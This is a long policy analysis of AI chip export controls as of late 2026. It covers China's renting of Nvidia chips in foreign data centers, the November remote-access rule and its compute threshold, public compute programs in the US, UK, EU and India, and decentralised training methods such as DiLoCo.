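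| Unapproved designer in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Packaging tests | None until BIS approves it |
| Unapproved designer in a D:1 or D:4 country outside D:5 | Packaging tests | None until BIS approves it |
| Designer in China or another D:5 country | Packaging tests | None |

The rule affects legitimate firms as well as front companies. For example, a Malaysian startup designing a small 7-nanometer chip for cameras could previously have relied on its packager's transistor count. Now, unless the startup gets approval, its foundry may need an export license. The rule may also reduce business for Korean suppliers, since six of the 24 packaging companies on the original approved list are Korean.

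TSMC began applying the rule almost immediately. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customers obtain US licenses. Chinese designers will mostly have to use the company's 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. These processes use flat transistors, so the presumption does not cover them. A 28-nanometer chip has less than a fifth as many transistors per square millimeter as a 7-nanometer chip, so it is poorly suited to training large models.

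### What a small firm can do

A small firm in Germany or Japan with no Chinese parent faces mainly commercial obstacles. The November rule also formally ended a worldwide license requirement for restricted chips, which the US had never enforced. So TSMC can probably ship a German firm's chips from Taiwan to Germany without a license, even if the presumption stands.

Approved or authorized status still helps if the firm wants its chips packaged in Malaysia or sold in a country where exports require a license. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing. Under the January 2025 rule, restricted chips qualified for this exception only if an approved or authorized company had designed them. A firm planning to do either should apply for approval before December 31.

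The firm can also design around the shortages. Tenstorrent, for example, uses ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM in its Wormhole and Blackhole chips. This avoids HBM contracts and can allow simpler packaging. These chips read data more slowly, however, so they suit smaller models better than large training runs.

A small firm in China can license a design if the licensor is allowed to sell it, but the firm cannot become an approved designer. An advanced foreign foundry would need a US license to make the chip for it. Buying the memory separately is also difficult, because the US requires a license to send China any high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimeter. A typical HBM3 stack provides 819 gigabytes per second from about 120 square millimeters, which is more than three times that limit.

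The remaining options are older processes abroad or a Chinese foundry. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, can make 7-nanometer chips, but it lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which raises its costs and limits its output. A small designer must also compete for that output with Huawei, which places far larger orders and has strong government support.

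## Renting abroad what export law forbids a firm to buy

China's largest technology companies can afford Nvidia's best chips, but US law bars them from buying most of those chips. Many of these companies have rented the chips in other countries instead, which was largely legal until recently. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required a license to supply chips to a data center that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

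### Why renting was legal when buying was not

The license requirement for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries dates from November 2023. For about a year, some sellers were unsure whether it still applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which moved the older requirement to a different part of the regulations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and companies then asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether it still enforced the older requirement.

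BIS answered on May 31, 2026, that it was. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, note that the guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centers to keep using their chips until further notice, but did not define the term. The allowance suggests BIS thought some chips had already reached Chinese-owned data centers abroad.

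The January 2026 policy of reviewing some direct sales case by case gives Chinese companies only a partial alternative to renting. It covers Nvidia's H200 but not the newer B200, whose total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 36,000 is far over the policy's limit. It also does not help Chinese companies that want to own chips in Malaysia.

BIS had long treated remote access differently from a sale. In a 2009 advisory opinion, it concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that a company that let foreigners use a program on its US server was not exporting the program, provided they could not download it.

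A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy B200s, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. The subsidiary could still legally rent thousands of the chips from a Malaysian company.

### How much Chinese companies rent

There is no reliable public total of these rentals. BIS gave no estimate when it announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but newspapers have reported several large deals.

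In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. According to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, would obtain about 500 Nvidia systems from the server maker Aivres and deploy them for ByteDance. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, or about $69,000 per chip including the servers. Together, the chips would be about as fast as 80,000 H100s.

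Tencent, the Chinese company that owns the messaging app WeChat, rented computing power from the Japanese neocloud Datasection. Wccftech quotes a Financial Times report that Datasection had won contracts worth over $1.2 billion from one large customer, which would use a large share of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips. The newspaper's sources said the customer was Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party.

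Some cloud companies have come to depend on Chinese customers. ByteDance accounted for nearly 75% of the British cloud company Nscale's 2025 sales, according to *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026). In early November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their capacity. Nvidia would have had little reason to set such a high limit unless some partners were near or above it.

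Chinese companies have also invested in the data centers themselves. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data center operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. A Chinese operator can own a building and its cooling equipment even if only another company can legally import the chips inside.

### Kimi K3 and the BIS review

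In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, whose benchmark results came close to those of the best American models. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips illegally and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Only the first accusation described a clear violation of export law.

A few days later, the enforcement arm of BIS began a review of how Chinese AI companies reach Nvidia hardware abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, relates Bloomberg's report that officials were drawing up one list of countries where black markets sent chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. Studying the second group was unusual for an enforcement office, since it had no law to enforce there.

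The administration's policy had been inconsistent before this. Stanciuc reports that the Commerce Department had shelved its own draft rules, including one to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. It was also unclear whether BIS could regulate cloud contracts, because its powers had developed around the movement of physical goods.

### Tencent's lease from Oracle

At the start of October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Tencent had signed a five-year lease for about 100,000 advanced AI chips in several Oracle data centers in Southeast Asia. The deal was worth about $7 billion, of which Tencent was to pay about $2.1 billion upfront. Dina writes that it was Tencent's largest overseas lease from a US cloud company. Tencent executives said the company would use its computing power first to train larger versions of its Hunyuan models and then to run them. Tencent's cloud business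 might later rent some of it out.

The price per chip-hour follows from these figures:

$7 billion / (100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.60

This price is less than half the $3.48 that ESDS agreed to pay Sharon AI for newer B300s, and well below the $2.74 that neocloud customers were paying for H100s in mid-October. A customer that orders 100,000 chips and pays early can expect a discount, and Tencent may have agreed on the price before rents rose.

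The low price also suggests that many of the chips were not Blackwells. Tencent would have paid $70,000 per chip over five years, about what the hardware in ByteDance's Malaysian plan costs per chip. Oracle would have had almost nothing left for electricity, buildings and staff. It could have made a profit at this price on an older, cheaper chip such as the H100.

On November 4 the Financial Times reported that Oracle had abandoned the lease after US officials raised concerns. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not respond to its requests for comment (Stan, 2026, *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports*).

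Tencent was also under pressure from senior officials of Guangdong, its home province, who visited the company and urged it to support Chinese chipmakers. EconoTimes' *Oracle Drops Proposed $7 Billion Tencent AI Chip Lease After U.S. Concerns* (2026) says this visit was separate from the US intervention.

Accounts differ on whether Tencent had signed the deal. EconoTimes and Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026) call it a proposal, but the October report said Tencent had signed it. If so, Tencent may already have paid some of the $2.1 billion, and it is not publicly known whether Oracle must repay any of it.

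US officials stopped the lease about two weeks before the new rule took effect. Oracle gave up an average of $1.4 billion a year in revenue. It was borrowing heavily at the time to build data centers, and its share price had roughly halved in a year.

### What the November rule requires

BIS released the rule in mid-November as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. In its announcement, BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

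The license requirement applies to the supply of chips, not to the rental contract. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which includes China. Under export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such use, so a seller with that awareness cannot avoid the requirement by failing to ask.

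This approach helps BIS with its legal problem because the agency already has authority over chip exports. Wiley Rein writes that the rule considerably narrows the agency's earlier position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

Several provisions make the rule harder to evade:

- It applies to data centers in any country.
- It covers indirect access, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a middleman.
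- It applies when a data center takes on Chinese customers after it has received its chips. The owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer then needs a license, even if that company had no part in the original sale.
- It covers US chips inside foreign-made servers. Export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of US parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not apply here.

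BIS will consider applications case by case, whereas it presumes it will deny applications for direct sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese company therefore still has a better chance of getting permission to use a B200 abroad if another company owns the chip.

Commercial recommender systems, the models that choose which products or videos to show a user, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok app relies on recommendations. However, the same chips can train language models, so the data center must know what its customer is doing with them.

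Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions." An operator could apply promptly and still miss the deadline if BIS takes too long to decide. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, so some operators may dispute whether they ever needed permission.

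### What the threshold allows

Computing power counts as significant when it exceeds 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, which is the TPP of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold corresponds to:

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

A data center would reach the threshold with about 333 B200s, which would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. If Tencent's 100,000 chips were H100s, the Oracle lease would have been about 130 times the threshold. ByteDance's plan for 36,000 B200s would be more than 100 times the threshold.

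A company can still train a capable model below the threshold if it is patient. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it used 2.79 million GPU-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. It used H800s, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as H100s but slower connections between chips. On 758 chips, the same work would take:

2,790,000 / 758 ≈ 3,680 hours, or about five months

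At $2.74 per chip-hour, the rent would be about $7.6 million. This covers only the final training run, since DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments. More efficient training methods would lower the cost.

The threshold allows enough computing power for small models, experiments and modest commercial services, but not enough to compete with the largest developers. A frontier-scale training run that keeps 100,000 H100s busy for three months would take about 33 years on 758 of them.

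The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at one time, but not the total it uses over a year. A Chinese startup could rent 700 H100s indefinitely, while a company that needed 2,000 for a single week would exceed the threshold.

The threshold applies to the combined computing power of linked data centers, meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Operators therefore cannot avoid it just by dividing their chips among several buildings. Three linked sites that each rented 300 H100s to a Chinese company would provide about 4.7 million units each and 14.2 million together. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with multiple sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese companies from the rest.

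A Chinese company might instead rent just under 758 H100s from each of several unrelated cloud companies. That could work for inference, but the connections between providers would be too slow to train a large model. If engineers linked the sites closely enough to train one model efficiently, the sites might also count as linked under the rule.

### Licenses for five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. BIS says these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that buyers there may pass chips to others who could not legally buy them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

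Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need this license, but someone in the transaction must report the shipments to BIS, monthly according to Stan. The exception does not cover the remote-access part of the rule. For example, Oracle could ship chips to its own data centers in Malaysia without a license, but it would need one if it knew it would rent a large number of them to Tencent.

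The table applies the rules to some typical cases.

| Case | License needed since November 19, 2026? |
|---|---|
| A US exporter ships H200s to a company in China | Yes; BIS reviews the application case by case if it meets the January conditions |
| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys B200s | Yes; BIS presumes that it will deny the application |
| A Malaysian neocloud buys B200s for Malaysian customers | Yes, under the five-country requirement |
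| A US cloud company installs B200s in Malaysia for US customers | No, but it must meet the reporting conditions |
| A US cloud company installs B200s in Malaysia and will rent 5,000 of them to a Chinese developer | Yes, under the remote-access requirement |
| A Japanese neocloud buys 300 H100s to rent to a Chinese startup, its only Chinese customer | No, because the total is below the threshold |
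| A Japanese neocloud buys 2,000 H100s to run a Chinese retailer's recommender system | No, because of the exemption |

Neoclouds from outside the US bear much of the licensing burden. Firmus, for example, will apparently need licenses for the chips it plans to install in Batam, Indonesia, in 2027 and 2028, while a US hyperscaler building there would not. Customers who worry about delays may prefer the US company, and lenders may hesitate to finance a neocloud before it has its licenses.

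BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions, stricter chip licensing and a lower status in the US export control system. These penalties could hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI, which gives governments a reason to police their data centers.

### Arguments for and against restricting rentals

BIS defends the rule on military grounds, arguing that developers can use rented computing power to train and run models that help develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. It calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls, since a developer can train the same model on a rented chip as on one it owns. The finished model is a file that the customer can copy to China and use long after the lease ends.

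Most known rentals have an obvious commercial purpose. Tencent, for instance, wants better models for its products and is adding AI agents throughout WeChat. But a company can adapt a general-purpose model for many uses, and the operator of a foreign data center can rarely tell what a customer will do with a model after training. In a license review, the US government can consider the customer and the purpose together, although it may have little evidence about the purpose.

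Renting also gives the United States some control that it would lose by selling chips to China. The owner can keep records of who uses a rented chip and can cut off a customer, on its own initiative or at US request, as Oracle reportedly did. Restrictions on renting may push Chinese companies toward smuggled chips, over which the US has no such control. The advantage is greatest when a customer needs the chips continuously to serve users, because a customer that has finished training and copied its model loses much less if cut off.

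The rule costs chipmakers and cloud companies sales, and Stanciuc expected Nvidia and its peers to fight any limit on overseas data centers. Each deal is small for Nvidia. The $2.5 billion of hardware in ByteDance's Malaysian plan equals about two and a half days of Nvidia's revenue, and part of it would go to other suppliers. A neocloud with one dominant Chinese customer faces a much greater risk. If Nscale lost a customer that provided three-quarters of its sales, it might struggle to repay its debts unless another company took the chips.

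The size of the loss depends on the market. During the shortage in October, a data center could probably have replaced a Chinese customer quickly and at a higher rent. By late November, chip rents were falling and SpaceX was looking for a new customer for about 50,000 H200s. In a weak market, the rule takes away some of the few customers able to fill a large site. But other renters would benefit, because they would face less competition for the chips.

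A longer-term objection is that the rule will strengthen China's chip industry. Companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips will spend more on Chinese ones, and those sales will pay for better designs and software. Tencent already backs the Chinese chipmaker Enflame, whose shares nearly tripled when they began trading in Shanghai in September.

Beijing was promoting domestic chips well before the rule, so the US cannot prevent this shift by allowing rentals alone. Chinese chipmakers have limited access to advanced manufacturing and memory, and extra orders cannot quickly change that. The rule will therefore probably reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers for the next few years. Its later effect is harder to predict because it depends on how fast Chinese manufacturers expand and how much they learn from the additional customers.

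The five-country requirement is harder to justify on military grounds, because it applies even to a chip that will serve a hospital in São Paulo. Its supporters can point to smuggling, as US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips. A license lets officials check a buyer before the chips leave, whereas if they investigate afterwards, the chips may already be gone. But US-headquartered companies are exempt, so officials do not check every buyer, and the exemption gives those companies an advantage over local ones. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also raises doubts about the choice of countries and the cost of compliance.

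Enforcement is also uncertain because officials must find out who ultimately uses thousands of chips in foreign data centers, often through several layers of companies. Tencent's arrangement with Datasection, for example, went through a third party. A reseller could divide a Chinese developer's order among several customer accounts, and the data center's operator might see only small companies registered in Singapore.

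Large rentals are easier to detect. A neocloud that borrows hundreds of millions of dollars usually has to tell its lenders who will pay the rent, and listed companies must disclose important contracts. Reporters have identified the Chinese customers in several such deals. A foreign operator also needs new chips every few years to stay in business, and BIS can withhold them. The rule will therefore probably do more to stop projects on the scale of Tencent's lease than to stop rentals of one or two thousand chips.

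Chinese companies may also be able to rent computing power in the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department, under both Biden and Trump, has been letting Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in US data centers. The November rule probably does not change this, because a chip that a US company buys and installs in Texas is never exported.

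This gap weakens the military argument, since a model trained in Texas is as useful to the Chinese army as one trained in Malaysia. US authorities can inspect a domestic data center and obtain its records much more easily than a foreign one's, but this helps only if they monitor the customers, who can evade a ban there without smuggling anything through customs. Many US sites are also short of space and electricity, so Chinese companies might not be able to move all their foreign rentals there.

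### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could give BIS clearer authority over remote access. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bipartisan bill that would bring remote use of controlled chips under export control law. In August, Stanciuc said the bill still needed Senate approval.

The November rule achieves part of the bill's purpose without new legislation. The bill would still matter if a court found that BIS had gone beyond its powers, for instance by requiring a license from a data center that imported its chips legally years ago. The bill could also let BIS regulate the rental itself, which might extend its control to Chinese customers of data centers in the United States.

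## Public and pooled computing capacity

Governments also supply computing power to firms that cannot buy AI chips, usually free or below the market price. A firm applies for a number of GPU-hours and, if approved, runs its jobs on a machine shared with other projects. Some startups and volunteers pool chips by linking hardware that different owners keep in different places and training one model on all of it.

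### Four public programs

| Program | Owner of the machines | Size | Companies that can use it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Federal agencies, universities and private partners | No single pool of chips | Under the pilot's rules, small businesses with federal grants | Free |
| UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) | Publicly funded; universities run the machines | 5,448 GPUs in Isambard-AI, plus smaller machines | UK firms, mostly through competitions | Free, but firms pay other project costs |
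| EU AI factories | The EU and host countries | About 24,000 GPUs in JUPITER, the largest machine | Mainly startups and small firms | Free for research and innovation |
| IndiaAI Mission | Private cloud companies | About 38,000 chips in late 2025 | Startups and other approved users | About ₹65 (under $1) per chip-hour |

NAIRR mainly matches researchers with computers owned by other organizations. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, began it as a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other agencies and 28 private partners, according to NSF. The partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years.

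In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations center, which will run NAIRR's portal, coordinate its suppliers and train users. That is $7 million a year, about a year's rent for one rack of 72 Nvidia B300s at November prices, so NAIRR will still depend on its partners for chips. NSF is also spending $100 million on regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

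The EU's AI factories are support centers built around public supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places JUPITER, in Germany, among the world's ten most powerful systems. When the factories opened to companies in 2025, a small firm could get up to 50,000 GPU-hours through a fast track and apply for more through a longer review.

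The EU now wants much larger sites, called gigafactories, with about 100,000 chips each. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU hopes to raise over €10 billion from public budgets and €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion was committed when the bidding opened.

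India's government pays part of the cost of renting AI chips instead of buying them. Cloud companies offer capacity at agreed prices, and the government covers up to 40% of an approved user's bill. This avoids the delay of building a public machine, but it only works if private companies have chips to spare. India has also made very large awards to a few developers. In April 2025 it promised the startup Sarvam AI the use of 4,096 H100s for six months to train a language model for Indian languages.

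### How a UK firm gets computing time

Under the UK's published rules for companies, a small firm with an early product can get 20,000 GPU-hours from UKRI, the national research funder, to use within three months. That would keep about nine chips running continuously for the whole period.

Competitions held in 2026, now closed, offered larger awards. *AI open access call* (2026) offered companies, universities and public bodies 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, in Bristol. The maximum equals about 160 chips running nonstop for a year. The government's venture fund offered up to 1 million GPU-hours per startup, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. A pilot scheme, *Cloud access call* (2026), offered about 20 small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 each in credits with commercial cloud companies.

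Each applicant to the open access call had to review up to five competing proposals, and the organizers grouped the reviewers so that no applicant's scores could affect its own ranking. The organizers then sorted the proposals into three tiers and gave the top tier priority. A partial lottery decided between proposals when there was not enough computing time for all of them. The call had 8 million GPU-hours in total, enough for only five awards of the maximum size.

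The computing time is free, but UK subsidy rules limit how much of a company's project it can cover. For a small firm doing industrial research, the compute can make up at most 70% of the project's eligible costs. A firm that wins 1.4 million GPU-hours, worth £2.8 million at an assumed £2 an hour, must spend at least £1.2 million of its own on staff, software and other costs. For experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, the cap is 45% and the firm must spend about £3.4 million. A firm with very little capital therefore cannot use the largest awards. The government can also pause a project if it needs the machine for something more urgent.

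Some firms that receive public computing time give the state a chance to invest in them. Tarre (2026), in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*, reports that Cosine, a London startup that makes coding models, received 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, and that the state's venture fund secured an option to join Cosine's next funding round. This resembles cloud companies' compute-for-equity deals, but on a much smaller scale.

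Demand for the UK's public computing capacity far exceeds supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that over 200 applicants requested more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Isambard-AI could supply only about 48 million in a year even if every chip ran nonstop, and startups share it with universities. Sovereign AI responded by doubling its startups' compute. The government has committed over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR) at least twentyfold by 2030, according to DSIT (2026), the science ministry at the time.

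### What hosts gain from AI developers

Some developers got computing time because a supercomputing center needed them. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that had released language models for download. Several of these projects could not have paid for their main training runs themselves.

Operators of new supercomputers need demanding jobs to expose faults. An administrator of Jean Zay, a French public machine, invited the AI company Hugging Face to stress-test it. The invitation grew into BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 people that trained the language model BLOOM. The project's supporters also persuaded the French government to pay for more GPUs. In Poland, the Cyfronet center needed to run benchmarks while building its Helios supercomputer, so it approached the SpeakLeash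 Foundation, which used the machine to train its Polish-language Bielik models.

Cloud companies and chipmakers also helped public and nonprofit AI projects. Google gave the National Library of Norway time on its TPUs on the condition that the library publish its research. Engineers from Google, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia helped AI Singapore, a national program, set up training on their hardware. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, worked with Intel and AMD. Such projects help Nvidia's competitors test their software and win other customers.

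These partnerships depend on timing, because a center needs stress tests mainly when its machine is new. If the host requires publication, a startup that wants to keep its model secret cannot take part. The study by Linåker and colleagues may make partnerships look easier to get than they are, because they chose projects that had released a model. A developer from Masakhane, a group that works on African languages, described Canada's shared academic machines as "good enough compute, not excellent."

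### Training one model on scattered chips

Ordinary training requires chips to exchange results after every step, which is too slow over the internet. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe methods that reduce this communication, often by a factor of about 500. One widely used method, DiLoCo, works as follows:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
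2. Each site trains its copy on different data for many steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its copy has moved from the starting point and sends that change to the others, often in compressed form.
4. The sites average the changes, apply the result to the starting copy and begin again from the new shared model.

The time between exchanges determines how busy the chips are:

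share of time spent computing = H × t / (H × t + s)

H is the number of steps between exchanges, t is the time per step and s is the time for one exchange. In the earlier example of a model with 10 billion parameters, each site must send about 40 gigabytes, which takes 320 seconds over a 1-gigabit-per-second link. If a step takes two seconds and the sites exchange results after every step, the chips compute for less than 1% of the time. Exchanging results every 500 steps raises the share to 76%.

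Prime Intellect, a startup, used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The sites exchanged updates every 38 minutes. The startup reported that the chips computed 83% of the time when the sites were spread around the world and 96% when they were all in the United States. It trained the model on about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 6 × 10²² operations.

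A pooled run completed in 2026 trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That implies about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run without approval. The developers reported that the model performed about as well as centrally trained models with similar compute budgets. According to Kryś and colleagues, earlier pooled models had done worse than others of their size.

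Training over slow links still usually produces a slightly worse model than training in lockstep, because the copies learn from different data and drift apart between exchanges before they are averaged. Longer gaps between exchanges and more sites tend to make the result worse, so engineers cannot keep lengthening the gaps to make up for a slower network.

Memory is a separate limit because, in the basic method, each site must hold the whole model and the extra values that training needs, about 16 bytes per parameter in total. A trillion-parameter model would need 16 terabytes at every site, equal to the memory of 200 H100s. Owners of home computers or a single server cannot take part in such a run unless engineers also split the model between sites, which requires much more communication.

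Pooled chips are also difficult to coordinate. They run at different speeds, and owners may withdraw them without warning. In an open network, the organizers must also check that participants did the work, since someone could send false updates to collect a payment or damage the model. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once gathered about 280,000 GPUs, but its work could be divided into separate tasks. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, is harder to divide. Later stages are better suited to scattered chips because machines can generate and grade practice answers separately.

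Large companies can use the same methods to combine their own data centers. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several sites, as Google did with Gemini 1.5. For small owners, pooling only helps them do more with the chips they already have.

Splitting a training run across sites also makes export controls harder to enforce. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could divide a run among several cloud companies to avoid rules based on its size. A Chinese firm could train one model on several rentals that each stay below the November rule's threshold, unless regulators decided that sites exchanging data every half hour count as linked.

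### Comparison with a frontier-scale run

The table converts public awards and pooled runs into H100-hours and total operations. It assumes that each H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and that the GPUs in Isambard-AI are as fast as H100s. The frontier-scale example is 100,000 H100s running for three months, though the largest runs of 2026 may have used considerably more.

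| Award or training run | H100-hours | Operations | Share of the frontier-scale example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK small-firm award | 20,000 | 2.8 × 10²² | 0.01% |
| INTELLECT-1 | About 42,000 | 6 × 10²² | 0.02% |
| Covenant-72B | About 330,000 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.15% |
| Largest UK award | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.6% |
| India's award to Sarvam | 17.9 million | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 8% |
| Frontier-scale example | 219 million | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

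Sarvam's award was by far the largest public award. Fully used, it would have supplied slightly more compute than went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts GPT-4's compute at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest UK award is about a tenth of that.

Even the UK award of 1.4 million GPU-hours is enough for serious work. It equals half the GPU-hours used in DeepSeek-V3's final training run, and adapting an existing open model takes far less. Renting that much computing time would cost about $3.8 million at $2.74 an hour, October's price for H100s from neoclouds, which is a large saving for a startup but trivial for a leading developer.

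A gigafactory with 100,000 modern chips could complete the frontier-scale example in less than three months, but only if its managers gave one developer the entire machine.

### Whether public capacity widens access

A government can help small firms in a way few private companies can. It has good enough credit to buy or reserve a large block of computing capacity, which it can divide into small awards, and it bears the loss if some of the firms fail.

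UK evidence suggests users value the service. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that a government-commissioned evaluation counted 414 AIRR projects at 43 universities, the heaviest users. About two-fifths of surveyed users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. But these users got their computing time free, and a survey cannot show how many would have succeeded by renting it. A companion report's central estimate is a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending, but this covers the UK's public AI compute investments more broadly.

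In a second study, the consultancy Technopolis estimates that national programs meet about 15% of UK demand for advanced compute. This figure is hard to believe, because the study puts total demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, the output of about 4 million H100s running nonstop. Fifteen percent of that is about 5 billion hours even at the low end, over 100 times what Isambard-AI can supply. Technopolis also acknowledges that its survey probably overrepresents people who use national machines.

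Public programs do little to reduce dependence on the main chip suppliers. Isambard-AI and JUPITER both use Nvidia chips, and Stan points out that the gigafactories will also rely on American chips. The UK has spread its purchases more widely, which gives researchers experience with alternatives to Nvidia. Its Dawn machine uses Intel chips, and the University of Cambridge built the newer Zenith with AMD and Dell. A government that buys chips during a shortage also competes with other buyers for them, and cloud credits give public money to the companies that already own most of the capacity.

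Large firms could also gain more than the intended users. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, warns that they may capture much of the value of public machines. UK rules offer some protection by letting small firms cover a larger share of their project costs with free compute than medium-sized firms can. The gigafactories are more exposed because private investors, if they supply two-thirds of the money, will probably expect much of the capacity or the income from renting it out.

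Political changes make public capacity harder to rely on. ITU cites the UK's cancellation of a £900 million supercomputer. The government has since promised up to £750 million for a new one in Edinburgh, but a startup that had planned around the first machine would have been set back by years.

### Proposals for a compute commons

Some researchers want users to govern shared computing capacity. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, builds on the work of Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Computing time resembles these resources because an hour that one user takes is no longer available to anyone else. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear membership, rules that link what people take to what they contribute, and penalties that grow with repeated violations. They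 also tend to let most of the people affected help change the rules.

Garrido-Merchán counts NAIRR and the European supercomputers as examples of pooled compute, but officials make most of the important decisions in these programs. Applicants to the UK's open access call review one another's proposals but do not set the budget or the criteria. NAIRR's new center plans a user forum that can give advice. A true compute commons would give users more control over decisions and probably require them to contribute money, chips or labor. Otherwise, members could use the machine without helping to replace its AI chips, which become outdated within a few years.

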